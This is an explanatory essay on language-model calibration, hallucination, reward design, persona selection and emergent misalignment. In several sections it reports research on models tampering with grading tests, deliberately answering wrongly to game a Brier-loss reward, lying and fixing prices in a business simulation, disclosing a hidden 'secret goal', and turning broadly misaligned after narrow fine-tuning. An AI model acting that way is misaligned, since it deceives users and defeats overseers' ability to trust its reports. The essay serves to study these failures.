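Base models usually give calibrated probabilities for the next token, so they are usually calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Open questions are harder to assess because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but have separate probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. A calibrated model's most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

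Pretraining doesn't directly target this kind of calibration, but there is a reason to expect it. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Scaling down the probabilities of every wording of its favorite answer so that they add up to 60% would save 0.033 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its log loss. They assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any saving that is easy for the network to learn.

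To make the adjustment, the model has to know how likely it is to end up at each answer before it writes the first word. This leads to three predictions:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Post-training on preferences or rewards can break calibration because it no longer minimizes log loss. (Training on demonstrations still does.)
- Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a base model, because the model doesn't know in advance where its reasoning will lead.

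The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually in the direction of overconfidence.

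One comparison separates the effect of the training objective from that of post-training in general. It used three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version trained on demonstrations, and that second version after further training with *direct preference optimization*, which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. The third was clearly miscalibrated, and the first two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this result, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

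Base models that reasoned step by step were *under*confident on mathematics. If 60% of a model's attempts reach the right answer and the rest are scattered over many wrong ones, its confidence is only 60%, yet its most common answer is almost always right. Models can therefore lose calibration without reward training. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's final answers from the question alone. The models for which this worked best were the best calibrated, which supports their explanation.

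### Calibration after instruction tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured *calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands by confidence. The table gives this error in percentage points.

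| Model | Error, base | Error, tuned | Error, tuned and in chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned and in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
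| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

Accuracy rose in every case while calibration got worse. Tuning caused most of the decline in calibration, and the chat format caused a little more. After tuning, the larger model in each family was better calibrated than the smaller one. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of demonstrations, preferences and rewards.

The tuned models' confidence in an answer was also higher when the answer appeared as their own. When the researchers presented the same answer as the user's, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked the models for it, and moved closer to accuracy.

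Even base models did badly when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, with calibration errors between 17 and 52 points. Minimizing log loss makes the probability a model assigns to each answer accurate, but it does much less to make the model's stated confidence accurate. The compression view's prediction therefore applies to the assigned probabilities, which most users never see.

A smaller experiment found no clear effect of reward training. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt and for sounding certain. Despite the paper's title, the calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 9.7 to 10.3 points, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.38). A version trained on correct answers had an error of 9.9 points.

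The training was short and used a KL penalty, and in a check before training, the model had often corrected the planted answers. Sahoo describes the starting point as "raw pretrained weights" but attributes these corrections to instruction tuning. If the starting model was already instruction-tuned, the experiment doesn't compare a base model with a reward-trained one.

There is little public evidence about newer commercial models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included calibration results, which showed that RLHF made calibration worse.

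### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

A calibrated base model can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose that texts about obscure people give a date of birth 99% of the time and call it unknown 1% of the time. A base model that has never seen a certain person's birthday minimizes its expected log loss by copying those frequencies and spreading the 99% evenly over 365 days. It will write a wrong date in almost 99% of its answers. It is calibrated because its confidence in any one date is only about 0.3%, but a reader can't see that confidence from a single answer. Saying "unknown" 99% of the time would avoid nearly all the errors, but it would add about 6.5 bits of log loss per birthday.

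Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a general lower bound on *hallucinations*, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. They begin with the easier task of recognizing whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do this by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. We then test this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. For a base model,

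error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − V/E − δ,

where V/E compares the number of valid replies to a question with the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and δ is zero, the model writes falsehoods at least 19.5% of the time. Log loss keeps δ small for the same reason as before: if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability in total, rescaling them would lower the loss.

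Classification must fail on facts that follow no pattern and don't appear in the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how common unseen items are from the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound doesn't cover facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get these wrong. Models also make errors for other reasons. For example, they miscount the letters in a word partly because they read tokens instead of letters.

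The bound doesn't make falsehoods unavoidable in a finished product, because a model can decline to answer, as OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out. A later version of the research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models after post-training "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here means how closely a model's probabilities match the training text. A model that says "I don't know" more often than people do departs from that text, but the answers it gives can still be right as often as its confidence suggests.

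### Why graded tests favor guessing

Post-training has reduced hallucinations and could teach models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because developers choose models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. When "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

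The table shows how two OpenAI models performed on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions. The last three columns give points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini despite making almost four times as many errors. When the researchers added one line to each question to explain that only correct answers would score, GPT-5-mini declined to answer just 1.5% of them, far fewer than before. It got 76.7% wrong and 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. This fits the utility view well, since the model's knowledge was the same in both tests and only the scoring had changed.

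In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated scoring rules. All four declined more questions as the penalty for errors rose, but they were too sure of their answers and still answered too many. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, every model scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering. A system that maximized its expected score with calibrated beliefs would not score below zero over thousands of questions.

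Accuracy scores can discourage caution. The researchers had a model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a 1-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this method. The comparison shows that accuracy tests reward guessing, but it can't show how much of today's guessing comes from developers' use of them.

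### When common answers win

Some tasks have one right answer that anyone can find by following a rule. In a *shift cipher*, for example, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. If a model has learned only to give correct answers, its accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the decoded message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that it would, because language models first learn to predict text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the best-known result, which is that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence, but only 13% when it was a low-probability string of words.

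The explanation uses Bayes's rule. The model doesn't apply the cipher perfectly, so suppose the coded letters favor the correct decoding over a rival by only 10 to 1. If the rival is 100 times as common in ordinary text, it ends up 10 times as probable as the correct decoding.

This supports the compression view less directly than it may seem. Someone paid only for correct answers would also favor ordinary sentences if the letters were hard to read and most messages were ordinary. Strange messages are far more common in the test than in real life, so this habit leads to errors. The results show that expectations learned from text persist, but don't rule out a model that uses those expectations to maximize its score.

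Training a model to reason reduced the effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...*, tested OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was also more accurate on probable answers when writing Pig Latin, reversing lists of words and swapping certain words with their neighbors. In all four tasks, o1 tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

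The frequency of the *task* mattered less for o1 than for earlier models. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, though using second letters, the less common version, took far more reasoning. On harder problems, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order, o1 was again less accurate on the less common version. McCoy and colleagues conclude that we need to consider every kind of training a system has had. They suggest that the bias toward common answers may persist because the model favors common text as it writes its reasoning, or because it selects between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look.

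The o1 tests are more than two years old, and later studies test the effect of common answers less directly. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions helped most with the less common cipher shifts, but that result is about how common the task is, not how common the answer is. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a lot of reasoning. Two Claude models made no errors in either condition. Accuracy that high can't show whether a model does better when the answer is common, so a new test would need harder problems.

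### Rewarding honest confidence

A defender of the utility view can reply that reward training causes overconfidence only when it uses the wrong score. A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when a forecaster reports its true beliefs. Log loss is one, and the Brier loss is another. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected Brier loss is

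p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when c = p. Right-or-wrong grading ignores c, so it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, used different rewards to train models to give an answer and then a confidence. They found that a proper scoring rule was not enough. The table gives the expected reward for answering as well as possible and stating an honest confidence. Deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence earns 0 under all four rewards.

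| Reward | 60% chance of being right | 30% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Minus the Brier loss | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| 1 point if right, minus the Brier loss | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 1 point if right, minus twice the Brier loss | 0.12 | −0.12 |

With the Brier loss alone, a deliberate error scores better than an honest attempt at either question. A model with 3 billion parameters did this in training, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. The same happened when the reward was the negative log loss.

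This is the dark room problem again, since the model made its results predictable by making sure they were wrong. In pretraining, where the model can't influence the text it has to predict, the same log loss produces calibrated probabilities.

When the reward for correctness is reduced by twice the Brier loss, a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. The researchers tested this reward on a set of questions from which they had removed some of the source material. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The model seems to have given up mainly where its estimated chance of being right was low. It gave up almost completely on one set of mathematics problems.

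A reward of one point for a right answer, minus the ordinary Brier loss, avoids the problem. The best expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model gains from being right as well as from reporting its confidence honestly. On a large set of mathematics problems, models trained with this reward were well calibrated and almost as accurate as those trained on correctness alone, which were the most overconfident. Results were similar for most other models and question sets. However, Tan and colleagues tested only small models, and another reward that was safe in theory reduced accuracy on easy problems in one set from 53% to 33%.

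The successful reward is also a weighted average of the penalty tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Each test has its own threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and not answering earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only if confidence is above t. A model that states a confidence of c answers on every test with a threshold below c. If each test has a weight of 2(1 − t), the model's total is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which equals one point for being right minus the Brier loss.

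These results support the reply that whether training damages calibration depends on the scoring rule and on what the model can influence, not on whether the score is called a reward. But they concern the confidence a model writes down, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often it gives each answer. If a model always answers "Leeds, 60% sure", its stated confidence could be perfectly calibrated, but 50 sampled answers would all be Leeds, so its measured confidence would be 100%.

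## Differing predictions about goals

The two views also differ about what a trained model will try to bring about. The compression view predicts that a base model has no preference among outcomes. The model can continue a pacifist's speech or a warlord's, and any goals in the text are the speaker's, not the model's. Post-training then makes one character, a helpful assistant, the usual speaker. The utility view predicts that reward training strengthens whatever earned reward, so the finished system may keep pursuing that in new settings, whichever character it seems to be playing.

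These predictions coincide in ordinary use, because a helpful character and a system that seeks high ratings would write much the same replies. Useful tests examine cases where training gave no reward, or keep the replies the same and change their context.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the fullest account of goals that fits the compression view. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or *personas*, and that post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. If so, we should predict what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

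They do not claim that the idea is original. They credit the pseudonymous janus, among others, whose 2022 essay *Simulators* treats a base model as a simulator. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) summarizes this view as the claim that a simulator can run any character latent in its training data but has no particular identity of its own.

Marks and colleagues treat each post-training example as evidence about the Assistant. Suppose a base model assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 2% to its being a saboteur. The programmer puts an unrequested security flaw into 1% of answers, and the saboteur puts one into 50%. One flawed answer in the training data multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 50, from 1 in 49 to about even. A second raises the saboteur's probability to 98%. Training adjusts parameters and doesn't calculate these odds,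 and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training is only this kind of updating.

Some odd behaviors of finished assistants fit the account well. When the researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is common in stories about dangerous AI, but it is hard to imagine a reward that would teach it. In another experiment they cite, training on outdated names for birds led a model to say that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect representations of emotion equally well in base models and instruction-tuned ones, so post-training apparently didn't create them.

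### Where the goals could be

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the system could also have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions on this without committing to any.

| Position | What has goals | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | The model runs the Assistant much as the laws of physics run a person |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple switch between them | After training for user engagement, the model changes character until one holds the user's attention |
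| Actor | A second humanlike character who plays the Assistant | An actor playing Hamlet adds a speech about actors' pay |
| Narrative | The story as a whole | A helpful assistant slowly becomes corrupt, as characters in novels do |
| Shoggoth (a fictional alien creature) | The model itself | The model plays the Assistant for reasons of its own, and could stop |

The compression view in its pure form implies the operating system position. The utility view allows the shoggoth, though it doesn't require one.

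A router could give a system an aim that none of its characters has. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to imitate a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so in that case the system deceives the user even though no character lies.

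Post-trained models often act like plain predictors without chat formatting. Given an unformatted request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a line in a programming notebook and produced the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because they usually see no coherent goals in the models outside chats, though the coin-flip experiment is an exception.

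### A fair coin that isn't

In the coin-flip experiment, a user assigns one task to heads and another to tails, and the message ends just before the user reports how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favors one of the tasks, such as calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and avoids the other, such as planning how to poison a city's water supply. Marks and colleagues made 50 prompts by pairing each of five favored tasks with each of five avoided ones, using both assignments of heads and tails for each pair.

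The base model typically gave each side of the coin about 50%. The post-trained model gave much more to the side that led to the task it favored. When heads meant the dice and tails meant the poison, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Encoding a fair coin with those probabilities would take 3.4 bits per toss on average instead of 1, so post-training made the model much worse at predicting coin tosses.

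In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open models with 400 prompts. The prompts also varied the order of the tasks, so that a bias toward the word "heads" or the first task would cancel out. Base models gave the harmless outcome a probability close to 50%, with one mild exception. Among six post-trained models that Nguyen studied more closely, the average probability ranged from 54% (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters) to 83% (Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion). Larger models mostly favored the harmless outcome more strongly, although one small Gemma model slightly favored the harmful one, which Nguyen couldn't explain.

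The developers of the OLMo models publish every stage of training, which makes it possible to see where the bias toward the harmless outcome comes from. The base model gave that outcome a probability of about 55%. In the chat version, the probability stayed near that level after training on demonstrations, then rose to about 70% after training on preferences between replies. A sister model went through the same stages, including reinforcement learning, but its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of the assistant's conduct. In that model, the probability stayed near the base model's level throughout.

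Neither view, in its simplest form, predicted this. A neutral simulator should treat the coin as fair, because nothing in the message favors either side. A system that had learned only to earn reward would gain nothing by writing "heads" in the user's turn, because post-training normally scores only the assistant's words. Nguyen also considers whether safety training taught the models something about users. That training contains many harmful requests, which should make a predictor expect more of them, but the tilt is in the opposite direction.

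The tilt follows the Assistant's own preferences. Nguyen asked the six models directly which task in each pair they would rather do. They always chose the harmless one, so Nguyen compared how strongly they favored it. The coin tended to be more lopsided in pairs where the preference was stronger (a correlation of 0.46 across the models).

Defenders of each position can explain the result. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the model's imitation of other speakers. On the narrative view, the model has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired the preference. Nguyen can't tell whether the traits leaked or the predictor changed as a whole, and proposes training models to play other characters to see whether the coin then lands the way those characters prefer. I think the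 experiment rules out a perfectly neutral simulator, but it is weak evidence that the model pursues aims of its own, because biasing one predicted word requires no planning.

G. and Lindsey found another way post-trained models treat the Assistant differently from other speakers. They measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities as it read its own and other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. For models with around 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token lower on the model's own text. The base version of Llama showed no such difference. The effect also appeared when the model played a pirate or a scientist, but entropy was lowest for the default Assistant.

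They interpret this as a shift from simulating a character toward acting as one. A system would benefit from recognizing its own words if those words affect what happens next. However, training on demonstrations alone, with no reward for consequences, produced some of the effect, and even base models become more certain after a run of unsurprising text.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehavior *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't arise in the original experiments when the code was secure,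 or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

The persona selection model uses the saboteur persona to explain both results. Insecure code that nobody requested is evidence of malice, but the same code requested for a class is evidence of following instructions. If the programmer and the saboteur would each comply with such a request 90% of the time, the flawed answer doesn't change the odds between them. The answer's code length is also much shorter, 0.15 bits instead of 5.7, so training has much less to correct.

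Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models with prompts that included an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then removed the instruction for testing. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behavior in each.

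They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere. Two of their tests support this. In one, an instruction with similar wording that didn't mention flawed code had no protective effect. In the other, they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar test with a character who writes in capitals worked less well. In a parallel study with the same main title, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training tend to work better as inoculations.

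This result is good evidence for the compression view's approach. The training replies were identical with and without the instruction, so an account based only on which replies the training reinforced would predict the same behavior afterwards. A defender of the utility view can answer that training reinforces replies in a context, and the context changed. That answer fits the result but doesn't explain why an instruction has to describe the trait to work.

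Later work shows that rewording the prompt removes less misbehavior than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved again when a test prompt resembled the training prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Models trained on diluted bad data behaved similarly. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but the rate was 22.3% when it was told to format its answers as code.

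A predictor can learn one character for prompts with a certain cue and another for the rest, so these results don't contradict the compression view. But they weaken the claim that a reworded prompt makes the training example innocent. If the model had learned only that the Assistant follows instructions, an instruction to write secure code shouldn't bring out malice, but Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that it did.

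A less dramatic interpretation, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow training "erodes" safety alignment. On this account the model loses some of its earlier training rather than adopting a villain's character. Erosion alone doesn't easily explain the results from one of Tan, Woodruff and colleagues' datasets, in which the answers only expressed unusual tastes in art and music. Training on them caused emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not, so the content of the data matters.

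In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict which test questions would draw misaligned answers. They could even do this using the base model's activity. This fits the idea that the narrow training draws on what was already in the model after pretraining. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, though much of that apparent effect came from a difference in reply length.

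Emergent misalignment also changes the probabilities that models assign to the coin's outcomes. Nguyen tested models narrowly trained on reckless financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probability of the harmless outcome fell from 54% to about 42% after the financial training, 43% after the sports training and 50% after the medical training. Users in the training data made only ordinary requests, so the models had no reason to expect worse behavior from users. In the larger Qwen models, the harmless outcome remained more probable, but by a smaller margin.

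### Goals that come from reward

Reward can produce goal-directed behavior without any characters to imitate. As Marks and colleagues acknowledge, networks that started from random parameters reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games. These networks had never read a story or a conversation, so their skill at pursuing a win must have come from training that rewarded winning.

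Such systems don't show what a reward-trained system will pursue in new settings. Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always green during training, so reaching exits and reaching green things earn the same rewards. If the agent is put in a maze with a red exit and a green wall, we can't predict from the reward record where it will go. Proponents of the utility view then have to say which goal training favors, and a natural way to choose is to ask which is simpler for the network to represent.

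For language models, the most relevant evidence comes from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the tests that grade its code. In 2026 several developers and outside testers reported models that cheated on tasks or pursued them recklessly. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profit, agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations.

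The utility view would predict this behavior if training rewards finished tasks and high scores more reliably than good conduct. The persona selection model can explain the same behavior as imitation of a ruthless businessman or an employee who cuts corners. A single incident rarely shows which explanation is right. Experiments that change how training presents the cheating are more informative.

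*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports such an experiment. Models became more misaligned on other tests at about the time they learned to cheat, and models that never learned to cheat did not. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, models that learned to cheat scored about as well on those tests as models that never did. The reward explains why models cheat, but whether they also misbehave in other ways depends on what the cheating implies about the character.

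The researchers then tried to convey the same message without the prompts, by training a model on documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model came to express this belief, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, and described its own cheating more favorably. But the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment. This result fits poorly with the persona selection model, because a character who sincerely considers cheating acceptable should be able to cheat without being malicious.

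Marks and colleagues do cite a case in which documents alone changed a character. A model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Together, these experiments suggest that a model can learn facts about its character from documents without using them to interpret what reward training reinforces.

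### The shortest way to fit post-training

Marks and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect goals to come from characters. After pretraining, a model can already imitate agents with many different goals in many situations. Post-training targets a fairly narrow behavior, helpful conversation that a knowledgeable and decent person could produce. Adapting an existing character should therefore be simpler than building a new source of goals. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

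Picking one of a million characters that a model can already imitate takes only 20 bits of code, whereas a description of a new agent would have to include its ability to plan. Nguyen's results are consistent with a small change. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, narrow training confined to a single direction of its internal activity removed about half of the tilt in the coin. But as Nguyen points out, a small change could also give the predictor as a whole a preference, so it doesn't prove that the preference belongs to a character.

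The argument depends on post-training staying narrow and fairly light. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reward training would give models more opportunity to develop goals unconnected with any character. The same could happen if developers trained models for work that no person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. However, newer training text also describes earlier AI systems, which gives models a ready-made character for some unfamiliar roles. The researchers had the impression that their account hadn't become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they report no measurements of this.

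### Goal-directed programs in the universal mixture

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different argument in a 2016 blog post about Solomonoff's mixture of all programs: even an ideal predictor might not be free of goals. Mark Xu (2020) developed this argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Suppose we use the mixture to predict the data from a camera. One program that fits the data consists of our laws of physics plus instructions for finding the camera in the simulated universe and reading its data. Another program simulates a different universe, in which intelligent beings evolve. They work out that someone elsewhere might be predicting with the mixture. To influence that person, they make some prominent feature of their own universe reproduce the camera's data. The copy is accurate until the person has an important decision to make, and then it changes to serve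 the beings' purposes.

The mixture gives shorter programs more weight. If describing each universe takes 500 bits and finding the camera takes another 300, the honest program is 800 bits long. If the hostile program also uses 500 bits to describe its universe, plus 200 to read the prominent feature and 50 to select our camera as the target, it is 750 bits long, so its starting weight is 2^50 times as large. I made up these numbers, and nobody knows the real ones.

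Christiano defends the hostile program's advantage in a later discussion, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He argues that cameras have no special role in the laws of physics, so a rule that happens to read one must be complicated. Beings who want to send a signal out can make it easy to find, such as by using star-sized structures or experiments at extreme energies, and they can try many such methods at once. If there were only a 1% chance that they would try, that would add just 7 bits to the program's description.

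His critic in that discussion replies that the beings can't observe which features of their universe the program outputs. However intelligent they are, they can only guess, and sensible agents might not spend resources on guessing. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether beings who lack the computing power to use the mixture could understand it well enough to control it. A reply to that post points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so the hostile program needs only a more efficient prediction method than the one it is trying to influence.

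Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that a computer inside the universe is doing the predicting, so it has no built-in reason to expect data from a camera rather than from the inside of a star. This makes the honest program longer than it might seem. But the hostile program's universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have enough computing power to run a great many simulations, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the mixture probably isn't hostile in practice.

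The error bound for Solomonoff induction limits the damage to 800 bits of log loss in this example, but it doesn't limit when the damage occurs. The beings would save their false predictions for the decisions that matter most.

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests avoiding the problem by limiting the programs' length and running time, which preserves a version of the error bound. Another answers that such limits would exclude any full simulation of our universe. The best remaining program might then be some other kind of efficient predictor, which could have goals.

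Neural networks can't simulate whole universes, so Christiano's scenario doesn't apply to them directly. The second commenter's worry is closer to real training. The compression view is right that log loss doesn't reward a model for having goals, but log loss doesn't penalize goals either. If a model with goals and one without make the same predictions on all the training text, their losses are equal, and a preference for short descriptions selects the simpler one.
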